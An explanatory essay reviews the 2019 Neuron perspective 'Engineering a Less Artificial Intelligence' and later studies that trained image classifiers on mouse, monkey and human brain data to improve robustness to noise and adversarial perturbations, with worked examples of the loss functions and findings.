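# "Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence": the 2019 proposal to improve machine learning with brain data

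## What did the paper argue?

*Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, by Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, is a perspective article about why artificial neural networks cope worse than brains with new situations and how neuroscience could help. It appeared in *Neuron* in September 2019 (volume 103, pages 967 to 979). Matthias Bethge, one of its five authors, is professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at the University of Tübingen. Fabian Sinz also worked there, in computational neuroscience and bioinformatics. Andreas Tolias and Xaq Pitkow each held posts in neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and in electrical and computer engineering at Rice University. Jacob Reimer was a neuroscientist at Baylor. They belonged to a group working in MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a program of the US intelligence-research agency IARPA that mapped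 a piece of mouse visual cortex partly to improve machine learning.

### Training, generalization and inductive bias

An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples with known answers, such as labeled photographs, through the network and adjusts the parameters to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. A high score on those examples means little by itself, because a lookup table would get one too. Engineers want the network to generalize, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data.

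Suppose two networks are trained to tell mugs from balls, using 1,000 photographs in which all the mugs have stripes and all the balls have dots. One network learns to sort by outline and the other by surface pattern, and both classify all 1,000 photographs correctly. On new photographs of dotted mugs and striped balls, the network that sorts by outline still scores 100 percent, while the one that sorts by pattern scores 0. The training photographs fit both rules equally well, so something other than the data determined which rule each network learned.

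That something is inductive bias, which is everything in a learning system, apart from the training data, that makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Sinz and colleagues treat it as the joint effect of many features of a learning algorithm, including the network's architecture and its learning rule. Every learning system, biological or artificial, favors some solutions over others. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* points out that even pure memorization is one solution among several. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, cited in the essay *Inductive Bias*, defines inductive bias more formally as the assumptions that must be added to the data for the learner's outputs to follow logically. For the first network in the example, the assumption would be that things with the same outline have the same name. This is a good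 assumption only because the task was to name objects. If the task had been to sort crockery by decoration, the second network would have been right.

"Bias" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with inductive bias. Social bias means that a system treats some groups of people unfairly, as when a hiring program marks down women. An inductive bias may or may not contribute to this. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average estimate, taken over many possible samples, and the true value, or E[θ̂] − θ. This kind of bias is connected to inductive bias, as a puzzle in *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) shows. What comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8? The formula 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) gives those four numbers exactly, whatever the value of c, and its fifth value is 10 + 24c. With c = 4/3, the answer is 42. A learner restricted to straight lines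 has to answer 10. That restriction is an inductive bias, and it keeps predictions from varying wildly when there are few data. But if the true curve bends, the straight line will be systematically wrong, and that error is statistical bias.

### From premises to proposal

The paper first argues that robust generalization needs good inductive biases. A learner with no assumptions could not generalize. If three new photographs each show either a mug or a ball, there are eight ways to label them, and such a learner must treat all eight as equally likely, whatever it saw in training. Its guess for each photograph is right in four of the eight cases, so it averages 1.5 correct out of 3, the same as guessing by coin flip.

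The no-free-lunch theorems, which date back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, make the point general. Philosophers of induction dispute how much the theorems prove. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) observe that the theorems presuppose purely data-driven algorithms, and that on this view every algorithm has an inherent bias that needs justification. They prefer to see many standard algorithms as dependent on a model that somebody supplies for each application. The difference hardly matters for the argument in *Neuron*, because on both views the assumptions come from outside the data.

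The networks of 2019 did have inductive biases, or they would not have generalized at all, but Sinz and colleagues argued that these were rather nonspecific and that the networks often learned patterns that held only in the training set. A nonspecific bias might look like the one described in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, from January 2025. It is a preference for simple functions, in which the prior probability of a function f falls as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) measures its complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description. The number of functions grows as 2^K, so the two exponentials cancel and complex functions do not collectively outweigh simple ones. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together have about a thousand times (2^10) the weight of the very simplest. This strong preference explains a good deal about why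 large networks generalize, but it does not particularly favor outlines over stripes, and it favors stripes where they give the simpler rule.

### The evidence of brittleness

*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), by Li, Brendel and colleagues, came out two months after the Neuron article, and its ten authors included all five from that article. Its introduction makes the same diagnosis, based on two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which are sensitivity to noise and to adversarial examples. These networks process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. A third weakness, reliance on texture, was much discussed at the time, and Bethge had co-written some of the main studies of it. The networks discussed here all date from 2019 or earlier.

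The most careful comparison on noise came from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, again including Bethge. They showed people and three well-known networks the same pictures, degraded in twelve ways, and asked for one of 16 categories. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, so they could not gain much from a second look. People and networks did about equally well on color changes. People did better on everything else, and by a wide margin under uniform noise, blurring and rotation. One of the networks, ResNet-152, labeled nearly every picture with strong uniform noise a bottle.

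The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of noise outperformed people on that kind. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at chance level (6.25 percent with 16 categories) when tested on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. As in the mug example, the network had learned a solution that fitted its training pictures but did not carry over to similar ones.

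Adversarial examples show a more artificial kind of brittleness, since somebody has to construct them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images altered too slightly for people to notice, but in a way chosen to change the network's answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the change as a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ between a natural image x, which the network may classify correctly, and the altered image x̃. The 2013 paper also found that an image built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different examples. This may support the argument about bias, because a flaw that persists when the training examples change may come partly from what the networks have in common. However, the different training sets were presumably similar in kind.

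The real evidence closest to the invented example of the striped mugs concerns texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that processed a picture only in small patches and averaged the evidence from all of them, with no information about where each patch had been. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 percent of the picture's area, the right category was among the network's five best guesses 87.6 percent of the time. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. So ImageNet, like the striped mugs, doesn't require a learner to put shapes together to score well.

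Ordinary networks tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested both with pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. This bias also helps to explain why noise causes networks to make mistakes. Robert Geirhos told Quanta Magazine, in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), that even a little added noise alters the texture in a picture, while it takes a lot to distort the object's shape.

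*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), has since challenged the texture result. It objects that the conflicting pictures had texture spread over the background as well as the object, and that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. When they shuffled the patches of a six by six grid, which destroys local shape, the same network kept 28 percent, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent, and people kept 76 percent. "Texture" was therefore probably the wrong word, or at least too narrow. The network with basic training still depended on small local features far more than people did, which is enough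 to support the 2019 diagnosis, but better training removed much of the difference without any help from neuroscience.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Sinz and colleagues argued that brains constantly generalize across comparatively drastic changes in their input. The noise experiments support this, since people coped with many distortions they had almost certainly never encountered before. Sinz and colleagues concluded that neuroscience can guide the search for better inductive biases by constraining how networks represent their input and how engineers wire them. They also predicted that the next generation of learning algorithms would come from more inductive bias, not from larger or deeper networks.

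The weak step in the argument is the inference from "brains generalize better" to "brains have better biases". The article states the problem for learners given identical training data, where differences in generalization must come from the learner. But people and networks have never had identical training data. A person has spent years looking at a moving world in rain, fog and bad light, while ImageNet consists of still photographs. The 2018 noise study listed architecture, training data and training methods as possible causes of the gap, but did not settle which was responsible.

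Some of the texture research suggests that changing the training data can reduce a network's bias toward texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on the result. The share of its choices based on shape rather than texture rose from 22 to 81 percent, and it withstood most distortions better than before. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported that architectures designed to match the human visual system relied on texture about as much as ordinary ones. A defender of the Neuron article can reply that the repainting worked because somebody already knew that texture was the problem, and that nobody can prepare a training set for every surprise. Networks trained on one kind of noise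 failed to handle another, which supports that reply. The reply is a fair defense of wanting better biases, but it leaves open whether those biases should come from brains.

The forecast about size has also had opponents. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) defends the trend toward a shrinking set of general models for seemingly unrelated problems, which is nearly the opposite of tailoring biases to each domain.

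### Zador's argument from the genome

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had published a related argument a month before the Neuron article, with more detail on where an animal's biases come from. Some networks of the time learned from more than ten million labeled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to collect that many. Many animals have far less time to learn than a child. A colt walks within hours, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome and does not result from clever learning.

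The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, and naming the target of one synapse takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome's three billion letters hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, too few by a factor of several hundred thousand. The genome must therefore encode a compact set of wiring rules. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it is useful, because short rules are likely to be general. So he advises engineers to look at the brain's wiring, and mentions the effort to map every synapse in a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex as one of the coming sources of information. Sinz and colleagues are also interested in architecture, but they add the brain's representations, which are its patterns of activity in response to what it sees.

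Zador also doubted that scaling up the methods of 2019 would be enough to produce even the intelligence of a mouse. His own account of evolution gives some reason to question this. He describes evolution as extracting statistical regularities from the world, as learning does, but over generations and from the lives of quadrillions of animals. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for supervised learning. If an animal's inborn biases summarize that much past experience, a network with enough data might acquire something like them through training alone. A few months later, in *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) asked whether brains themselves learn by the same kind of brute-force fitting as evolution and large networks.

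## How can brain recordings change what a network learns?

The Neuron article describes three ways to use neuroscience in machine learning. Engineers could base a network's tasks and training data on perception and behavior. They could train the network to respond to images as recorded brain cells do. Or they could copy the brain's structure, using the wiring maps from MICrONS.

### Learning from perception and behavior

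Geirhos and colleagues used the behavioral route when they trained a network on repainted ImageNet pictures, which shifted it from texture toward shape. Designing the pictures required no brain recordings, because psychologists had known since at least the 1980s that people recognize objects mainly by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* helps explain why the repainting worked. Networks learned to classify ambiguous pictures by shape at least as easily as by texture, and of the factors the study examined, the training data mattered most. So the networks were already able to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to favor it.

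This route works only for differences that somebody has already noticed, while brain recordings might transfer useful preferences that nobody has identified yet. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) argues that recordings also have an advantage over copying the brain's structure, because neuroscientists still know too little about it to reproduce whatever makes brains generalize well.

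### Measuring similarity in the brain

Li and colleagues worked with recordings of thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The units of an artificial network do not correspond one to one with a mouse's cells, so there is no obvious way to compare them directly. But in both systems one can measure how alike the responses to two pictures are, which is called the pair's representational similarity. If pictures of a fox and a dog evoke nearly the same activity in the mouse, they should do so in the network too.

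Brain cells are erratic, and a cell may respond strongly to a picture once and hardly at all the next time. Li and colleagues therefore showed 100 of their pictures ten times each and used the repeats to give every cell a a weight:

w_a = σ_a / η_a

The subscript a labels the cell. The signal, σ_a², is the variance of the cell's average response across pictures. The noise, η_a², is the variance of its responses to the same picture, averaged over the pictures. Suppose a cell's average responses to two pictures are 10 and 20, so that σ_a is 5. If its responses to each picture also have a standard deviation of 5, its weight is 1. A cell with the same averages but a standard deviation of 20 has a weight of 0.25.

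Multiplying each response by its cell's weight gives a long list of numbers, r_i, for each picture i. The researchers subtracted the average list over all pictures, r̄, which leaves what is distinctive about the response to each one. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

S_ij = (r_i − r̄) · (r_j − r̄) / (‖r_i − r̄‖ ‖r_j − r̄‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the double bars mean the length of a list, calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. With two cells, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0, and (3, 4) and (−3, −4) score −1. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the similarity, because it depends on the pattern of activity and not on its overall strength.

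### Why use a response model?

The similarities taken directly from the recordings were too noisy to use as a training target. The mice saw 5,000 of the 5,100 pictures only once, so the noise in those recordings couldn't be averaged out over repeats. For the 100 repeated pictures, similarities from single showings had a correlation of just 0.39 with the averages over repeats.

So Li and colleagues trained a response model, a network that predicts how recorded neurons respond to an image, and computed the similarities from its predictions. For the same 100 pictures, these predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with the averages. The model was a small convolutional network with three layers. Its inputs included the picture, the position and size of the mouse's pupil, and the mouse's running speed. Li and colleagues gave less weight to neurons that the model predicted poorly, and averaged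 the similarities over eight recording sessions. This gave them a similarity for every pair of 5,000 pictures, or about 12.5 million pairs.

They gave three reasons for preferring the model to the raw data. The model always produces the same output for the same input, so its output has no random noise. They had also regularized it heavily, meaning that they had trained it in a way that discourages fitting accidents of the data, so its predictions were more likely to reflect features to which the cells respond reliably. Finally, it could separate the effects of eye and body movements from the effects of the picture.

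A simulation in Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, shows how noise can erase the benefit of training on brain data. An artificial "teacher" network, trained to withstand adversarial examples, stood in for the brain. "Student" networks were then trained on unaltered inputs, using either the teacher's labels alone or its labels and representational similarities. With the smallest training set, matching similarities raised the students' accuracy on adversarial examples from 45 to 62 percent. Training students directly on adversarial examples raised it to 68 percent. In a version with photographs, adding noise to the teacher's activity reduced the benefit of matching similarities and eventually eliminated it.

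The simulation also helps explain why responses to clean pictures could help a network with distorted ones. A student that has to match the teacher's internal activity must copy some of its method, and that method may still work where a shortcut to the same labels would fail. The simulation doesn't show whether a mouse is a good enough teacher.

A network trained with a response model learns from the model rather than from the brain, so any preference of the real cells that the model misses is lost. A NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues raised this concern and asked how accurate the model was. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* projects that a model needs about 8 hours of recording in mouse V1, 3 hours in macaque V1, or 26 hours in macaque V4, a later visual area, to capture 80 percent of the variation in a cell's responses that the picture could explain. These are best cases, because the underlying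 studies mostly tested their models on pictures similar to the ones used for training. Accuracy on unusual pictures may matter more here, since the purpose is to help networks outside their training data.

### The similarity penalty

With a target for each pair of pictures, Li and colleagues could add a penalty to an ordinary training objective:

L = L_task + α[arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

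Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss, L. L_task measures how badly the network does its job. For classification it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category, so it is 0 for a network that is certain and right. S_neural is the similarity of two pictures according to the response model, and S_CNN is their similarity in the convolutional network. α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0 the network trains as usual. Li and colleagues used α = 20 for their main results.

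The function arctanh(x), which equals ½ ln[(1 + x)/(1 − x)], stretches the range from −1 to 1 into the whole number line. Statisticians use the same transformation to make correlations more nearly normally distributed. Here it makes differences near the ends of the scale count for more. The gap between similarities of 0 and 0.1 contributes about 0.01 before multiplication by α, while the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 contributes about 0.14. The extra weight seems sensible, because two pictures with a similarity close to 1 are nearly interchangeable to the mouse, and a small departure from that is large in relative terms.

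Suppose the response model gives a fox and a dog a similarity of 0.2, and the network gives them 0.6. With α = 20, the penalty is 20 × (0.693 − 0.203)², or about 4.81. This is as large as the task loss from giving the correct category a probability of less than 1 percent, so training will strongly push the network to represent the two pictures less similarly. When the network's similarity falls to 0.3, the penalty is only about 0.23. This is roughly the task loss from giving the correct category a probability of 80 percent, so the two goals now have similar influence on training.

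A deep network has many layers, each with its own similarities, and it is not clear in advance which of them should resemble V1. Li and colleagues picked five layers, spread evenly through an 18-layer network called ResNet18, and combined them:

S_CNN = Σ_k γ_k S_k

S_k is the similarity in layer k, and the weights γ_k are positive and add up to 1. They start at 0.2 each, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. One problem with using a simple average instead is that errors can cancel. If one layer has a similarity of 0.6 and another −0.2, their average matches a target of 0.2 although neither layer does. This can also happen with trainable weights, but in practice nearly all the weight ended up on a single layer, which then had to match the target by itself. It was usually layer 5, but this varied between runs. With α = 16, for example, the weight ended up on layer 5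 in two of three runs and on layer 9 in the third.

The pictures the network learned to classify could differ from the ones the mice had seen. At each step, Li and colleagues ran a batch of labeled photographs through the network to get the task loss, then a batch of picture pairs from the mouse experiment to get the penalty, and adjusted the same filters to reduce both. This roughly doubled the training time, to about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, the network needs no brain data to classify new pictures.

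### Neural co-training

A network can also learn to predict the brain's responses themselves. Safarani and colleagues, who included Sinz and Tolias, credit the Neuron article with proposing this as the "neural co-training hypothesis". The hypothesis is that if one network classifies pictures and predicts neural responses using the same early layers, those layers will take on some of the brain's useful biases.

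Their network was a version of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. They attached a second output to its fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had found to be the best layer for predicting responses in macaque V1. The second output, or readout, predicts how strongly each recorded cell will respond, while the remaining layers go on to classify the picture. Both tasks shape the layers below the branch, and only classification shapes the layers above it. The combined loss is:

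L = (1/σ_c²) L_CE(θ, ψ_c) + (1/(2σ_n²)) L_MSE(θ, ψ_n) + log σ_c + log σ_n

L_CE is the classification loss, the same −ln p as before, and L_MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted neural responses. θ is the set of parameters that the tasks share, while ψ_c and ψ_n are the parameters specific to the classifier and the neural readout, respectively. The two σ's set the balance between the tasks, and the network learns them during training.

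This way of balancing losses comes from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. They trained one network to label the objects in a scene and estimate distances, and found that the results depended heavily on the relative weights of the tasks. Searching for good weights by hand was slow, because a single trial often took days. They treated each σ as a measure of how noisy a task is. A larger σ_n reduces the weight of the neural task, but it also increases the log σ_n term in the loss, which discourages σ_n from growing without limit. Without the log terms, training could bring the total loss close to zero just by making both σ's very large, and the network would learn nothing.

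For a given prediction error, the total loss is lowest when σ_n² = L_MSE, and for a given classification loss it is lowest when σ_c² = 2L_CE. Suppose L_MSE is 0.04 and L_CE is 1. The weights on the two losses are then 12.5 and 0.5, and each weighted loss comes to 0.5. A 10 percent improvement in either task lowers the total by about the same amount, whatever units the losses are in. But with the fixed α of Li and colleagues, the brain data influence training less, relative to the task, as the match improves.

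Like Li and colleagues, Safarani and colleagues used a response model to remove the variation between showings of the same picture, but they also used it to create new data. They trained it on responses to 24,000 pictures and then had it predict responses to all 100,000 pictures in their classification set, most of which the monkeys could not have seen. Every training picture then had both a label and a set of predicted neural responses, so the two tasks had equal amounts of data. This required no further animal experiments, but the method depends on the response model being right about unfamiliar pictures.

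### How tightly do the methods constrain a network?

Li and colleagues considered co-training with a linear readout, which predicts each cell's response as a weighted sum of the network's features, and argued that matching similarities is the tighter constraint. A readout can compensate for large changes in the network. Suppose a layer has two features, and two pictures give them the values (1, 1) and (1, −1) after subtracting the average. The similarity of the pictures is 0. A readout predicts a cell's response as three times the first feature plus twice the second, which gives 5 and 1. Now multiply the first feature by 10, which gives (10, 1) and (10, −1). The readout can make the same predictions by changing its first weight from 3 to 0.3, but the similarity has risen to 99/101, or 0.98. Similarity matching would therefore severely penalize a change that co-training allows.

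The readout can also give a feature a weight of zero, so a co-trained network could keep a feature that the brain does not use, such as a fragile detail of texture, if it had room for the features the brain does use. The similarity-matching penalty discourages such a feature, because an extra feature that varies between pictures will generally alter the similarities. The penalty still allows some changes, since rotating all the lists of features together leaves every cosine unchanged.

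Some researchers have deliberately chosen a looser constraint, since a tighter one is not always better. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained networks to move a simulated arm, using recordings from the motor cortex of macaques. They subtracted a term from the task loss that was proportional to the correlation between weighted sums of the network's activity and weighted sums of the cortical activity. This encourages the two systems to share some structure without requiring all their similarities to agree. They did not need a response model to deal with noise, because their data covered only 36 different reaching movements and they could average the activity for each one. Such averaging is simple but impractical with thousands of pictures.

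There is a theoretical reason to care about the features that a brain does not use. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyzed a simplified version of the problem in which the task, the brain's responses and the learner are all linear. Pitkow was also an author of the Neuron article. Their learner first fits a response model, and then chooses task weights β to minimize:

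(1/n_T)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖(I − P)β‖²

The first term is the average squared error on n_T training examples, with inputs X and correct answers y. In the second term, P keeps the part of β that relies on features the recorded cells respond to, so (I − P)β is the part that relies on all other features. λ plays the role of α.

Suppose that, in the example of the striped mugs and dotted balls, the recorded cells responded to outline and not to surface pattern. Sorting by outline would then incur no penalty, while sorting by pattern would incur a penalty of λ, so the brain data would break the tie between the two rules. (Real V1 cells respond vigorously to stripes, so this particular tie would need recordings from somewhere else.)

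Lewis and colleagues showed that, with large amounts of data, all the benefit comes from the features that the brain ignores. The penalty is zero for features the brain responds to, so the learner still has to work out how to use them from the task data. If the same holds for real networks, which are far from linear, a method that lets a network keep features the brain ignores loses much of the benefit of the recordings. But the penalty can also do harm, because a task may require something the recorded cells ignore. In the linear model, a fixed penalty helped when task examples were scarce, but with enough examples the learner did worse than one that had never used brain data.

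## Did training on brain data make networks more robust?

In two early tests of the Neuron article's proposal, networks trained with brain data handled distorted pictures better than ordinary networks did. Later studies suggest that much of the improvement came from a bias toward coarse detail, which engineers can produce without brain recordings.

### Recordings from mice

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 V1 cells at a time while mice looked at 5,100 grayscale photographs for half a second each. They trained ResNet18 to classify small grayscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-category collection, while penalizing differences between the network's similarities among pictures and those measured in the mice. With the strongest random noise added to the test pictures, this network was right about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the same network trained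 without the penalty and 10 percent for guessing. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

To test whether any such penalty would have helped, Li and colleagues also tried other targets. They shuffled the mouse similarities, so that each pair of pictures got the value for some other pair. They also took similarities from the layer of VGG19 that most resembles V1. Both targets helped with noise, but less than the real mouse similarities did. Similarities calculated directly from the noisy recordings, without a response model, didn't give the same boost either.

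The results for adversarial examples were similar. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that made each network misclassify a picture, so a higher number means a more robust network.

| Target of the penalty | Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | Overall change (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
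| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Training with the real mouse similarities raised the L∞ figure by 0.0009. Shuffled similarities, which held no information about which pictures look alike to a mouse, raised it by 0.0005, more than half as much. The gain was also small in absolute terms. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the resulting figure of 0.0034 is less than the step between neighboring shades in an ordinary image file with 256 shades of gray. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, reached 0.029, more than eight times as much. However, it requires a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues point out that it protects much less well against kinds of change it did not target.

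### Recordings from monkeys

Safarani and colleagues used electrodes to record the responses of 458 V1 cells to pictures shown to two macaques. They co-trained a VGG-19 to predict these responses and to classify small grayscale photographs in 200 categories. Then they tested it on 14 kinds of image distortion that had not appeared in training, each at five strengths. The co-trained network was more robust than an ordinary one on 9 of the 14, mainly noise, blur and digital distortions such as heavy image compression. It did no better than the ordinary network on weather distortions such as snow and fog.

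Co-training on shuffled responses did not help, whereas shuffled similarities had helped in the mouse experiment. The training methods may explain the difference, because co-training automatically gives less weight to responses the network cannot learn to predict, while the similarity penalty has a fixed weight.

The brain data shaped only the first five convolutional layers, so even perfect data could not have made the whole network robust. To find out how much robustness those layers could provide, Safarani and colleagues trained a comparison network, called the Oracle, on an equal mixture of clean and distorted pictures, with an extra penalty if different distortions of the same picture produced different outputs at the fifth layer. Then they froze the first five layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean pictures.

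Safarani and colleagues also used the Oracle in place of a monkey as the source of V1 responses. They fitted a readout to the Oracle's frozen layers to predict V1 responses to clean pictures, then co-trained a new network on those predictions. Although its training included no distorted pictures, the new network was nearly as robust as the Oracle in most cases. As in the teacher-student simulation, responses to clean inputs were enough to transfer the source's robustness. They report that the network co-trained on monkey data was often close to the Oracle in robustness too.

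They then varied the mixture of the two tasks across 60 training runs. Networks that predicted the monkeys' responses better were also more robust, even after allowing for their accuracy on clean pictures. With shuffled responses, this relationship was about 200 times weaker. This is good evidence that something in the monkey data mattered, but it doesn't show what that was. Li and colleagues had called this the most important question about their own results, because engineers who knew the answer could build the useful property into a network without recording from animals.

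### Could pixels replace the recordings?

V1 comes early in visual processing, so the similarities between its responses to different pictures might not differ much from the similarities between the pictures themselves. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) tested this idea on the mouse experiment by calculating cosine similarities from the pictures' pixel values instead of from brain responses. These pixel similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the V1 similarities from the response model.

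Using the pixel similarities as the target of the penalty made the network somewhat more robust to noise and to one adversarial attack, but not to another. Attias and colleagues then simplified the target with a threshold, T:

S_target = 1 if S_pixel > T, −1 if S_pixel < −T, and 0 otherwise

They mostly used T = 0.8, so a pair of pictures with a pixel similarity of 0.9 gets a target of 1, and a pair with 0.5 gets a target of 0. (In practice they used targets just short of 1 and −1, because the arctanh in the penalty is infinite at those values.) The network learns to represent nearly identical pictures the same way and most other pairs as unrelated. This plausibly helps with small distortions, because a slightly noisy copy of a picture is nearly identical to the original.

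With this target, the same kind of network was about as robust as with the mouse data, both to random noise and to an adversarial attack, the Boundary Attack. Even 100 pictures were enough for a meaningful improvement. Both versions failed against another attack, SimBA, so they may work in similar ways.

So the mouse recordings were probably not necessary for most of the benefit that Li and colleagues found. However, Attias and colleagues compared their method with data from only one area of the mouse brain, and used small pictures. Later visual areas may hold information that a simple comparison of pixels can't supply. They also tested only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a network but not inspect it. Li and colleagues had also used attacks with full access, and the pixel method may not defend against those as well as the mouse data. Attias and colleagues chose values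 for T and the penalty's strength that improved performance on distorted pictures, so the tests partly guided the method's settings. The brain data was also useful in developing the method, which they found by analyzing the mouse similarities.

### The preference for coarse detail

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), including Bethge, Tolias and Pitkow from the Neuron article, offered a more general explanation in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. Waves with a low spatial frequency are wide and carry coarse structure, such as the outline of a large object, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Random noise consists largely of fine detail, and so do the adversarial changes that fool ordinary networks. A network that relies on coarse structure should therefore be less affected by either.

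To test this, the researchers made hybrid pictures that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, such as the coarse shape of a dog with the fine detail of a truck. They varied the cutoff frequency between the two photographs and found the cutoff at which a network was equally likely to choose either label. On a scale where 1 is the finest detail the picture can hold, this cutoff was 0.528 for an ordinary network and 0.371 for the network trained on mouse data. The mouse-trained network therefore needed less of the coarse photograph to choose that photograph's label. Monkey data had a smaller effect, lowering the cutoff from 0.426 to 0.376.

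Brain data helped most with high-frequency noise, which also fits the explanation. The monkey data did not help with the weather group (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness), perhaps because these distortions mainly affect low frequencies.

The difference between the species may come from their eyesight and the size of the pictures. A typical mouse V1 cell responds best to a pattern with about 0.04 cycles of light and dark per degree of the visual field. The pictures in the mouse experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so this pattern would repeat only 2.7 times over a picture's height. Macaque cells respond best to about 2.43 cycles per degree, and their pictures were about 6.7 degrees high, which gives 16.3 repeats. If this explains the difference, the mouse data made the network robust partly because mice see poorly. That explanation is compatible with the theory in *How Much is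 Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* that brain data can substantially improve robustness by teaching a network what to ignore.

If robustness depends on coarse structure, blurring images should also make a network more robust. The 2023 study put a fixed blurring filter in front of an ordinary ResNet18, with no brain data, and this network was about as robust as several that engineers had designed for robustness. Stronger blurring eventually made performance worse. The networks designed for robustness also relied more on low frequencies than ordinary ones did. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) had already found that the frequency preferences of robust networks were closer to those of macaque V1.

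Low frequencies may not account for everything the monkey data contributed. Safarani and colleagues had examined this by reconstructing noisy pictures from the activity of the co-trained layer while limiting the reconstruction's total contrast. Under this limit, the reconstruction favors the features to which the layer is most sensitive. To a good approximation, it keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of each feature, where λ is the layer's sensitivity to the feature and γ grows as the limit gets tighter. With γ = 1, a feature with λ = 9 keeps 90 percent of its strength, and one with λ = 0.1 keeps about 9 percent.

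Reconstructions from the monkey-trained network had less background noise and stronger edges than those from the ordinary network. Safarani and colleagues then filtered the original noisy picture to match the reconstruction's mix of frequencies. The filtered picture still had more noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction, so a change in the network's preferred frequencies doesn't fully explain the difference. The monkey-trained network also emphasized the regions of a picture that tend to attract people's gaze. The experiment didn't test whether these differences in what the network represents cause its robustness.

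### Networks guided by human brain scans

Evidence from later areas of the human visual system challenges the low-frequency explanation more strongly. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people looking at photographs to train models that predict responses in seven visual areas, from V1 to TO, a region further along the object-recognition pathway. They then trained a separate ResNet18 for each area to classify pictures while matching that area's predicted responses.

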